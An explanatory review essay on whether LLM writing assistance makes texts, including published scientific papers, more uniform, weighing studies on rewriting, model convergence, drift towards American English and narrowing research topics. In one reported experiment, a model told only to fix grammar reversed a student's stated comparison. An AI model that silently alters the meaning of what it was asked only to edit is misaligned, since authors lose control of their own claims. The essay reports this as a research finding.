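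Some of the lost variety was worthless, since on tasks with checkable answers, part of the drop came from the models making fewer distinct mistakes. An LLM judge also preferred the trained models' stories to the untrained model's more than 97% of the time. A provider that trains its model for quality can therefore give each customer a better text while unintentionally narrowing the model's range.

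More varied wording can also hide a loss of variety in meaning. As the first Olmo version was trained, the score for word variety in its stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By contrast, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers' code had become more alike in syntax while their ways of solving the problems stayed diverse. Measuring one kind of variety is therefore a poor way to estimate the other.

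Default instructions also make texts more alike. Chat products commonly begin with a hidden instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites evidence that even the fixed formatting of a chat reduces variety. Thousands of scientists then type some version of "polish this abstract", which contains nothing that would lead the model to treat one author differently from another.

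How alike the texts come out depends on how the author uses the model. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to an LLM. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, for example to look things up or get advice, and their essays varied in meaning about as much as the control group's. The essays of people who had the model write much of the text clustered tightly, away from everyone else's.

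### Polishing a thousand abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) is the largest study of rewriting. It covers more than 880,000 texts, but most of these were used to analyze trends. For the experiment on variety, the team had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 computer science abstracts from arXiv and 1,000 stories from Reddit, all from before ChatGPT.

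The team scored every text for writing complexity and compared the variance of the scores before and after. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it falls when the scores bunch together, whether the texts become simpler or more complex. The main result is a fall of 21% to 50% across datasets and models. The figures for two of the instructions, to rephrase the text and to correct its syntax and grammar, show how much the result depends on the kind of text.

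| Model and instruction | Change in variance, scientific abstracts | Change in variance, Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance halved in fiction. It changed less in abstracts, perhaps because scientists already write them to a formula, and it rose when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts' grammar. Variance also makes the changes look larger than they would to a reader, because it squares each text's distance from the average. When variance falls by 21%, the typical distance shrinks by only 11%, since the square root of 0.79 is 0.89. Even a 50% fall shrinks it by only 29%.

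Sourati and colleagues tracked the same kind of score in 80,238 arXiv abstracts, 318,490 Reddit stories and 379,583 local news articles, starting in 2018. The variance of the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. After its release, the monthly decline became nearly three times as steep, though there was no sudden drop. The share of abstracts that a detector classified as AI-written also helped to predict the variance over the following five months. That is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, although other changes during the same period could also have contributed. The abstracts come from only two fast-growing fields, language processing and computer vision, so they are weak evidence about published science as a whole.

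The other trends are harder to interpret. In the news articles, variance fell sharply when ChatGPT appeared, but the amount of AI writing did not predict the changes. On Reddit it did predict them, but the statistical model used the previous 20 months of data for each prediction, and the series ends only 24 months after ChatGPT's release. That leaves very little data for testing such a long delay.

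### Does the meaning change as well?

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting largely keeps the content. They compared the embeddings of each original and its rewrite, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95, where 1 means identical. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that LLMs consistently alter what people meant to say.

Researchers took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many different directions, while the models changed it more and mostly in the same direction.

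One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America is not ready for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, which was supposed to be editing for grammar, removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The edited sentence still concludes that America is not ready, but the reason it gives now supports the opposite conclusion. A change like this would introduce an error into the Discussion section of a scientific paper.

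The models' versions differed more from the original when the researchers left out the experts' comments. Those comments covered content as well as grammar, but following them doesn't seem to explain why the models changed the text so much.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. An embedding summarises a whole passage, so an abstract that has lost one "perhaps" can easily score above 0.95 because it still describes the same proteins and experiment. The high scores are therefore good evidence that polishing keeps the subject and most of the content, but much weaker evidence that every claim keeps its original strength. The kind of text probably matters too. Student essays are personal and opinionated, and the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% even when told to make minimal edits. Scientific abstracts contain fewer personal touches to remove, and Liang and colleagues found that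 proofreading abstracts with an LLM barely changed their estimate of how much text was LLM-written.

In the essay experiment on money and happiness, heavy LLM users were 68.9% more likely than the control group to take a neutral position. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs. Heavy use may not account for the whole difference in neutrality, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the LLM, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let a model write the essay.

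Peer review is the only scientific writing that Abdulhai and colleagues studied. They selected about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that had one review by a human and one that a detector classified as LLM-generated. Scores in the LLM reviews were one point higher on average. These reviews also contained fewer comments on clarity and significance, and more on reproducibility and scalability. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so better papers cannot explain the higher scores. But reviewers who let an LLM write the whole review may be unusually lenient or hurried, which could explain some of the difference. Because a model generated these reviews, they provide little evidence about what happens when a scientist asks a model for edits.

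### The average effect on people's work

Concern about AI and uniformity grew after a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers with help from GPT-4 produced stories that were more creative but also more alike. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI.

They found a small effect in the expected direction. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of *d* = 0.334, which means the average similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher among AI users. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a random score from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Publication bias, the tendency of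 journals to prefer positive results, did not explain the effect.

According to Dolan's (2026) report on the study, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, AI increased similarity most when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. The increase was smaller for open-ended exercises like listing uses for a paperclip, and the researchers found no clear differences among these exercises, writing and visual art. Much scientific work is closer to solving a defined problem, so the average may understate the effect on it. But the studies covered creative tasks, and experiments with actual research ideas are a better guide.

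De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect in real-world comparisons, such as essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and signs that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI. Both results rest on few studies. The meta-analysis compares using AI with not using it, so it can't show whether using a wider range of models would reduce the uniformity.

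### Would using several providers help?

Whether having several AI companies makes texts less alike depends on how much their models differ in the phrases they use. Suppose a second model writes "suggest that" 77% of the time and "show that" 12%, and otherwise matches the sharpened column above. Two authors using different models would then receive the same phrase only 19% of the time. If half of all authors used each model, a random pair would match 40% of the time. That is well below the 61% when everyone uses the first model, but still above the 33% for people writing alone. If every company's model chose phrases at the same rates as the first, the figure would stay at 61% however many companies there were.

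Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested 22 models and 102 people on standard creativity tests. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. The main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer. One test asked for creative uses of ordinary objects such as a fork or a book. On a scale where 0 means identical, two people's answers differed by 0.738 on average, and two models' answers by 0.459. Judged one at a time, the models' answers were slightly more original than people's, so a user would have no reason to suspect a problem.

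Wenger and Kenett then compared five versions of Llama, all from Meta, using more objects. The average difference among them was 0.441, compared with 0.445 among models from different companies. Using different companies' models therefore added almost no variety, although a test with only five Llama models could easily have missed a modest benefit. The form of the answers also explains part of the gap between models and people. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, the averages were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the original size.

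Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used a larger and more realistic set of requests. They took 100 open-ended questions people had asked chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but say the exact causes are unclear because the companies are secretive.

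A similarity of 0.71, the lower end of the range between companies, is about what one would expect from models with different ideas. It looks very high next to the scores for randomly paired answers to different questions, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to one question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, they found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

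The objection doesn't remove the whole effect. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers to the same question passed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers involved a river. Nobody has measured how often people would also choose a river. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so models that do so may be accurately reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but didn't use them because they suspected that LLMs had written most of them.

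Newer models still produce similar answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, repeated answers from a single model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had found for older models. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models released since 2023 and found that their answers to open-ended questions had grown more alike.

Different prompts can make the models' answers somewhat more varied. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average difference between models' answers rose from 0.459 to 0.576, about two-fifths of the way to the average for people. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for the style of a poet known for startling images spread the answers out and made the most common idea less dominant. But the effective number of distinct ideas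 rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A scientist who wants a clear abstract is also unlikely to use such a prompt.

None of these comparisons between providers used scientific text. Sourati and colleagues did give abstracts to models from three companies, but they measured how much each model reduced the variety among the abstracts and didn't test whether the three models converged on the same style. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models from three companies shifted student essays in the same direction. Open-weight models also give uniform answers. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the original answers of 43 open-weight models from Jiang and colleagues' study and found that 90.2% of the models' metaphors for time involved a river.

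## Has published scientific prose become more uniform?

LLMs make texts more alike in experiments, but co-authors, reviewers and editors also shape a published paper, and an LLM may have written or edited only a few of its paragraphs. Researchers have therefore looked for convergence in the published literature. Two large studies from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other, but both may be right because they counted different things. One found that the share of text resembling recent papers has more than tripled. The other found that most trends in scientific writing continued much as they had before ChatGPT.

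### What "more uniform" can mean

Scientific prose can become more uniform when individual papers repeat the same few words, when the papers in a collection resemble one another, or when a group of authors moves towards an existing style, such as that of American scientists. These changes need not happen together, as two invented twelve-word abstracts show.

| | Abstract about a drug | Abstract about bees |
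|---|---|---|
| Before polishing | The drug slowed the tumours. The mice on the drug lived longer. | Bees stay home when it rains. When it rains, bees skip flowers. |
| After polishing | These findings underscore the drug's pivotal role in prolonging survival among mice. | These findings underscore the weather's pivotal role in shaping foraging among bees. |

Before polishing, each abstract has only eight different words, and the two share none. After polishing, neither abstract repeats a word, so each has a more varied vocabulary, but eight of the twelve words now appear in both. Someone who read only the drug abstract would notice the richer vocabulary but not the shared template.

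The pair has also moved towards American usage only if Americans write that way. If LLMs have a style of their own, authors everywhere could grow more alike while moving away from how American scientists used to write.

### Vocabulary within a paper

The simplest measure of how varied a text's vocabulary is divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Long papers score lower because they repeat common words, so Bekkerman and colleagues averaged the ratio over every run of 50 words. They found no significant change of direction after 2022 in any of their five disciplines. In computer science, vocabulary had been growing more varied since 2015, and it resumed that growth in 2023 after a pause.

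Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, looked more closely at natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They compared 20,259 papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from July 2023 to the end of 2024. Some differences between the periods would come from new research topics, so they also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022, with ten prompts based on ones that colleagues and students reported using. A change that appears both between the periods and in GPT-3.5's revisions probably comes from LLMs.

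Almost all the words that changed in both were general ones. Technical terms such as "embedding" and "prompt" rose or fell with the research itself, while in published papers "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common relative to "use", "good" and "then". "Utilize" also seems to have lost some of its meaning. Newer papers use it less often to mean "get the most out of" and more often to mean just "use".

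The results on variety are mixed. The improved passages scored lower on one index of vocabulary and had less varied verbs, but scored higher on another index. Raccuglia (2025), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Academic Writing*, a master's thesis at the University of Padova, found that LLM revisions made the vocabulary of abstracts more varied. The result depends on the index and the kind of text, so variety within a paper is poor evidence of whether scientific prose has become more uniform.

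Miletić and Falk's results also suggest that the overall change in style is small. They tried to predict which period a five-sentence passage came from, using 24 features such as word length, punctuation and sentence structure. Given one passage from each period, their statistical model would put the two in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

### More papers with a close relative

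Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, report the strongest evidence that papers have become more alike. The two MIT mathematicians searched CORE, a large collection of open-access research, for papers in eight fields, from astrophysics to psychology. For each field and each year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 target papers with 3,000 papers from the preceding five years, for a total of 26,400 target papers.

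The comparison pool had to stay the same size because the literature keeps growing. Suppose a paper has a one in 10,000 chance of resembling any given earlier paper. Its chance of resembling at least one would be 26% among 3,000 earlier papers and 45% among 6,000, even if nobody wrote any differently.

They cut the papers into passages of 160 words and used embeddings to score how similar two passages were. A pair counted as a match if it scored at least 0.84, where 1 means identical, and shared at least six specialised terms. They excluded any pair with an identical run of five words or an author in common. The method finds passages that discuss the same subject in different words and excludes outright copying.

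From 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.432% of a paper's text matched an earlier paper in the pool. By 2025 the average had roughly tripled to 1.343%. A quarter of the 2025 papers contained at least one match, and matched text made up about 5% of those papers on average. That 5% share had changed little since 2015, so the rise came almost entirely from more papers containing matches.

Doron-Arad and Mossel found that one paper cited the other in only 5.3% of the matched pairs, and nearly all the growth was in pairs without a citation. A missing citation need not mean misconduct. One pair they invented to illustrate a match explains how starlight passing through a planet's atmosphere reveals which gases the atmosphere contains. Many papers about distant planets need such an explanation, and their authors may never have read one another's work.

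The pattern also appeared in a second database, Europe PMC. A search there used three of the same terms and covered almost entirely different papers, and the matched share rose from 1.556% to 2.972%. The starting level was much higher than in CORE, which suggests that the percentages depend heavily on the collection and the choice of fields, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than the level.

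Doron-Arad and Mossel then tested whether the matched passages shared an idea as well as a subject. Claude Sonnet 5 summarised each passage in at most 20 words without access to its match. Claude Opus 5 then compared the summaries and classified 614 of 9,943 pairs as expressing essentially the same idea, 155 from the six years up to 2020 and 459 from the next five years. The average number per year was about three and a half times as high in the later period.

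This is weaker evidence about ideas than it may seem. The analysis covered only passages that the search had already matched, and the number of matched pairs of papers more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2025, so the number of same-idea pairs would have risen steeply even if their share of the matches had stayed the same. About 94% of the pairs did not meet the standard for the same idea, and papers in the pairs that did could agree on a piece of background but report quite different discoveries.

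### A rise that began before ChatGPT

The increase began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. Doron-Arad and Mossel found that the line that best fits the yearly averages is flat until 2020 and rises steadily from 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release.

The published averages allow a rough check on whether the matched share rose faster once scientists had ChatGPT. If the share had risen in five equal steps from 0.432% to 1.343%, two-fifths of the rise would have happened by 2022, and the mean for 2021 to 2025 would have been 0.979%. The actual mean was 0.976%. Different paths can produce the same mean, but this one gives no sign of a sharp acceleration.

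Doron-Arad and Mossel do not claim to know the cause, but they consider LLMs a plausible contributor because the models spread conventional phrasing. They see LLMs as speeding up a convergence already under way. They also mention older forces, such as electronic access, which concentrates attention on the same papers, and disciplines that reward familiar framing. Those forces existed well before 2021, so they don't explain why the share was flat until then. Covid-19 fits the date better and gave many researchers a shared subject, but by 2025 the share had also risen in astrophysics and quantum computing.

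The samples might be part of the explanation. The papers were the first eligible results in CORE's search ranking and not a random selection, and the ranking may favour different kinds of paper from different years. The two researchers did test for this in several ways, for example by adjusting for paper length and publisher and by comparing higher-ranked with lower-ranked results, and the overall increase survived. (They also disclose that ChatGPT helped to draft their manuscript.)

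### Averages that barely moved

Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign that LLMs had made science more uniform. Usage trends changed around 2022 for only about 7% of common words. Of these, 71, including "delve", became more common and then declined again.

Those words are a small share of the text. In arXiv papers from 2025, the 20 words with the clearest surge made up about one word in 180 in abstracts and one in 400 elsewhere. Their frequency had more than doubled since 2015, which is easy to detect in millions of papers, but the other 99% of the words could be as varied as before.

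The team measured how much the technical terms in two papers differ using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if the papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. Random pairs share few terms, so their average distance is about 0.98. In computer science, the average fell by 0.016 over the decade. The decline began years before ChatGPT and, if anything, slowed after 2022.

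Computer science papers have also become more alike in structure. The share that follow a standard order of abstract, introduction, related work, conclusion and references grew from 25% in 2015 to 55% in 2025. This trend, too, was well under way before ChatGPT, so a researcher who compared only 2022 with 2025 could easily have attributed it to LLMs.

The biomedical results are less settled than the study's main text suggests. Most of the apparent narrowing disappeared when the team removed stock phrases, but a small amount remained in the health sciences. By the team's own calculation, the data without those phrases were about seven times as probable if the narrowing had sped up after 2022 as if it had not.

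That result depends almost entirely on 2025. When Bekkerman and colleagues left that year out, the evidence for a faster decline disappeared. In the life sciences, the evidence was inconclusive with or without 2025. The team had only three yearly figures from after 2022, and they acknowledge that these can put an upper limit on how much faster the decline became but can't rule out a faster decline. If the average for 2026 is also low, the health sciences will start to look like a real exception.

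They also removed the stock phrases only from the analysis of technical terms. When they measured distance using all words, health and life science papers still converged significantly faster after 2022. Standard notices probably account for much of this, but nobody has measured how much.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The average distance between random papers is a poor way to detect the kind of change that Doron-Arad and Mossel found. Suppose a field publishes 100,000 papers a year, and LLMs give every paper a near twin, cutting the distance between the twins from 0.98 to 0.5. Each paper would still be just as far from the other 99,998, so the average distance would fall by only about 0.000005. A random sample of pairs would almost certainly miss the change, but anyone who compared each paper with the one most similar to it would see the change in every paper.

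Counting only the pairs above a cut-off has the opposite weakness, since it can make a small shift look dramatic. If similarity scores followed a bell curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, about 0.26% of them would exceed 0.84. If the average rose to 0.72, a shift that few readers would notice, about 0.82% would exceed it, roughly three times as many.

Doron-Arad and Mossel checked for a general shift of this kind in one field, bioinformatics. Among random pairs of passages from different papers published in the same year, the proportion scoring above 0.84 stayed low and roughly stable, which agrees with the flat averages that Bekkerman and colleagues found in most disciplines. But the share of text with a close match in earlier papers rose. The literature as a whole seems to be about as varied as before, while more papers contain a passage that closely resembles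 one in a recent paper.

The stock phrases that distorted the biomedical analysis are unlikely to explain the matches. Doron-Arad and Mossel removed licensing and funding notices and ignored the beginning and end of each paper. They still found the trend after excluding passages about technical methods. Claude later screened the matches and classified only 344 of 10,287 as lacking scientific content.

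The number of real matches their search misses is harder to determine. In a test with known answers, 99.6% of the pairs it flagged were correct, and it found 81% of the true pairs. But they had made those true pairs by rearranging blocks of words within a single passage, and such pairs are easier to recognise than two scientists' independent descriptions of the same thing. They also tried cut-offs from 0.82 to 0.90, and the increase persisted in most fields.

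Even in 2025, almost 99% of the text had no close match among the 3,000 papers in the pool, so most readers might find the literature as varied as before despite the tripling. Raccuglia likewise found no significant convergence in the vocabulary or meaning of more than 60,000 abstracts from 2020 to 2024, mostly from the fields where LLM use spread fastest. The study by Sourati and colleagues described earlier measured a different property, the complexity of arXiv abstracts, which converged faster after ChatGPT.

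### Are LLM users the ones converging?

A trend across the whole literature can't show whether LLMs caused it. Better evidence comes from comparing papers that show signs of LLM use with papers that don't.

Liang and colleagues used embeddings to find the nearest neighbour of each computer science abstract on arXiv, then split the abstracts into the half closer to their neighbours and the half further away. By September 2024, LLMs had altered an estimated 23.0% of sentences in the closer half and 18.7% in the other. The difference also appeared within each of three subfields.

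To check whether heavy users simply worked in crowded fields, the team compared papers from 2023 with papers from 2022. Papers with high LLM use were closer to their nearest neighbours from 2023 than papers with low use were, but the two groups were about equally far from their nearest neighbours from 2022. If crowding were the explanation, the heavy users' papers should also have been unusually close to the 2022 papers.

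This favours the view that LLMs made the abstracts more alike. But a topic that became crowded only in 2023 would produce the same pattern, and in computer science, research on ChatGPT and its rivals is an obvious candidate. Those papers would have had many close neighbours in 2023 and few in 2022, whether people or LLMs wrote them.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, found a similar pattern in 69,209 health informatics papers. Titles and abstracts that a classifier labelled as LLM-assisted were closer to the centre of their topics than the others. Feng and colleagues point out that this could mean clearer writing or less distinctive writing, and that a paper can sound entirely typical of its field and still report something new. The papers labelled LLM-assisted also cited a wider range of topics, the opposite of what one would expect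 if LLMs were narrowing every aspect of papers.

The classifier learned to recognise LLM assistance from abstracts that an LLM had rewritten, so it may be more likely to flag any abstract that sounds conventional. If so, some of the flagged papers would be close to the centre of their topics because their human authors wrote conventionally, not because an LLM had helped.

Cong and Zhu (2024), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, studied which authors' writing is converging. They had GPT-3.5 revise abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, then trained 48 classifiers, one for each combination of eight fields and six kinds of revision. They estimated that by the end of 2023, authors had used the model to revise about 22% of new abstracts in computer science, 11% in biology, 10% in physics and 3.5% in mathematics.

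In most fields, junior researchers who used the model came to write more like senior ones, though they hardly did so in mathematics. Those who didn't use it showed no such change. The model's revisions help explain the shift, because they resembled senior authors' writing on eight of eleven features, such as shorter abstracts and more use of the present tense. Native and non-native speakers of English also came to write more alike, but only if they used the model.

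The results for mathematics fit those of Bekkerman and colleagues, who found that vocabulary changed least in mathematics papers. Something that affected every field equally, such as new journal rules, would not explain why the convergence was weakest where scientists used LLMs least.

Some of the convergence that Cong and Zhu found among users comes from their method. They identified users by how closely their prose resembled GPT-3.5's, and papers chosen for resembling the same thing will tend to resemble one another. The papers their classifiers flagged before ChatGPT were all false positives, while many of those flagged afterwards were correctly identified, and that change alone would make the flagged group more alike. Their finding that only men's writing converged on the model's style is also hard to explain, since men and women used the model at similar rates.

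### Moving towards American English

In the largest study of convergence, *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) investigated whether scientists outside the United States now write more like Americans. They examined 5.65 million papers published from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author at an institution in a non-English-speaking country. They counted a paper as LLM-assisted if its title or abstract contained a marker word whose use had at least quadrupled in that field. About 6% of the papers met this criterion.

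They then measured how similar each title and abstract was to those of every paper by an all-American team in the same field and year. To reduce the influence of subject matter, they compared assisted with unassisted papers from the same journal and year. The gap between the two groups was stable from 2021 to 2022. Relative to 2022, the assisted papers had moved 0.15% closer to the American papers by 2023 and 0.4% closer by 2024.

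These changes are small. The average similarity was already 0.82, and the shift of 0.004 by 2024 is roughly an eighth of the typical variation between papers, which is about 0.03. The true effect of LLMs could be larger, because many papers without a marker word in the abstract will also have been written with LLM help. When the team required two marker words instead of one, the effect was smaller and appeared only in 2024.

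The shift was greater in papers whose authors all worked in one country, and greater still if that country's language was far from English. It was 0.2% in the social sciences and 0.5% in engineering. Filimonovic and colleagues also report a stronger effect in lower-impact journals, but the difference is tiny, since both estimates for 2024 round to 0.004.

American scientists use LLMs too, so both groups might have been moving towards ChatGPT's style. To check this, the team repeated the analysis with American papers from 2021 as the benchmark and found much the same convergence, so authors were moving towards a style that existed before ChatGPT. They moved even closer to papers in leading American journals, though the team notes that convergence is easier to detect when the benchmark papers are very similar to one another.

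Whether the style is specifically American is less certain. Averaging a paper's similarity to every American paper is equivalent to comparing it with the average American paper. An abstract that loses its peculiarities will tend to move closer to that average, and probably to the British or German average too. The team's alternative benchmarks were all American, so they can't distinguish a shift toward American style from a shift toward generic prose.

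The marker words that Holzwarth and colleagues counted show a gap between countries closing. By 2025, these words were at least as common in Chinese biomedical papers as in British ones. None of these studies shows which companies' models the scientists used.

### A lower barrier or a single norm

Filimonovic and colleagues describe LLMs as a partial "linguistic equalizer". Scientists who didn't grow up speaking English have long spent more time on their papers, paid for professional editing, or moved abroad to improve their English. An LLM offers similar help almost for free. The shift towards American style was strongest among authors who probably had the least help before, as one would expect if LLMs were replacing editors and English-speaking colleagues.

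On this view, more uniform prose could make science more diverse. Filimonovic and colleagues compare the change to opening a country to trade, which brings in new competitors and gives everyone more to build on. If good work from Vietnam or Brazil is no longer rejected because of its phrasing, journals will publish a wider range of ideas, even if the writing styles are more alike. Their paper cites research in which LLMs raised output most at institutions outside the English-speaking world.

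Nobody has yet shown that LLMs bring in researchers who would otherwise have been shut out. Feng and colleagues found that LLM-assisted papers more often had first authors from non-English-speaking countries, but that would also be true if those authors had always published and now used LLMs to save time. Acceptance rates would be a more direct test, but Filimonovic and colleagues didn't have data on them.

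Scientists may instead be assimilating to a norm they had no part in choosing. This would produce the same measurements, because authors who start furthest from American English have the furthest to move. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions moved both the content and the language of writing towards Western conventions. If the same happens in science, the newcomers would bring fewer new ideas than the comparison with trade suggests.

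Whether readers gain or lose may depend on who they are. Miletić and Falk asked 20 researchers in natural language processing to compare 200 pairs of passages, each a human original and a version improved by GPT-3.5. Overall, the researchers found the improved versions clearer, more exciting and slightly more authentic, but had no significant preference on trustworthiness. But the five whom Miletić and Falk interviewed afterwards were mostly negative about LLM writing.

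According to *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025), LLMs may help more people write science while making some of it harder for wider audiences to read, because the prose becomes denser and explains less. Raccuglia also found that LLM revisions were more concise but often harder to read. Specialists may prefer text that leaves out explanations students would need.

Filimonovic and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that academic reviewers are biased against non-native English, so cleaner prose should help. But they also cite a study by Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), which found that complex language, traditionally associated with more success in peer review, is associated with less success when a paper is LLM-assisted. Sophisticated prose no longer shows that the author worked carefully, and reviewers may have begun to distrust it.

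That distrust can again fall on non-native English speakers. Liang and colleagues describe research by Lepp and Smith in which peer reviewers treated words like "delve" as a sign that the author might not be a native speaker. AI-writing detectors have also wrongly flagged non-native speakers' work more often than native speakers' work. Some authors now remove the words ChatGPT added to their drafts, so they still have language editing to do.

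## Does AI narrow the questions and ideas that scientists pursue?

Papers can become more alike in wording while still differing in substance. The polished abstracts about a drug and about bees shared most of their words, but one was still about cancer and the other about insects. Papers can just as easily make the same claim in almost entirely different words, as in "the drug slowed the tumours" and "growth of the cancer fell under treatment". Measuring prose therefore can't show whether scientists are asking fewer kinds of questions.

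### How writing help could reach the ideas

When a scientist asks a model to draft an introduction, the draft explains why the study matters and which gap in knowledge it fills, and the scientist may plan the next experiment around that gap. A model that suggests related work also influences what scientists read, and if it tends to suggest papers that are already famous, many scientists will start from the same ones. A model influences the choice of research question most directly when a scientist asks it for a hypothesis.

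Scientists who use AI for one of these tasks often use it for others. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 816 scientists in which those who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to use it for other research tasks, such as finding information and framing ideas. Signs of LLM writing are therefore a rough guide to wider AI use. But a study that finds a difference between LLM users and other scientists can rarely show which use caused it.

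### Papers that use AI as a research tool

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI itself.

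To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained BERT, a language model older and much smaller than ChatGPT's, to recognise titles and abstracts from AI journals and conferences. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Measured against experts' labels, its F1 score was 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that were flagged. One of the model's mistakes was a geology paper about "deep" uncertainty. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are good at recognising images.

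Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't. Much of this advantage probably has other causes. Hao and colleagues also matched scientists who took up AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar early records but never used it. The differences were far smaller, with the AI users receiving 24% more citations a year and publishing 10% more papers by the tenth year. Prolific scientists also have more chances to be counted as AI users. If one paper in a hundred uses AI, a scientist with 30 papers has a 26% chance of having used it at least once, compared with 3% for a scientist with three papers.

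The narrowing appears when AI papers are considered together. Each paper's embedding places it as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each field, the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, and calculated the average position, *c*, of each group. They defined a group's "knowledge extent" as the distance from *c* to the paper furthest from it:

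knowledge extent = the largest value of ‖*p* − *c*‖ among the group's papers *p*

Across 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The samples had to be the same size because a larger one is more likely to include a paper far from the centre. Even so, a single outlier can determine the extent. If 999 papers lie within 10 units of the centre and one lies 15 units away, the extent is 15. But AI papers were also more concentrated on a measure that takes every paper into account, so outliers don't explain the whole difference.

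The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI, so it does not mean that science has lost a twentieth of its topics. Papers that share any specialised method might cluster in the same way, because the method suits some problems better than others and its vocabulary appears in all their abstracts. Hao and colleagues checked whether AI's citation patterns were unusual by comparing them with nanotechnology's. The same comparison for knowledge extent would have shown whether AI papers cluster more than papers about other new technologies do.

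They attribute the clustering to AI's need for data. Across topics, AI was more common where abstracts mentioned data more often, and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. A topic's funding and earlier citation record were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used. Fashion may also contribute. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) warns that scholars may start choosing topics for the opportunity to use AI, because they expect it to make their work more visible. They would have some reason to expect this, since the AI papers in the *Nature* study received about twice as many citations a year as the others.

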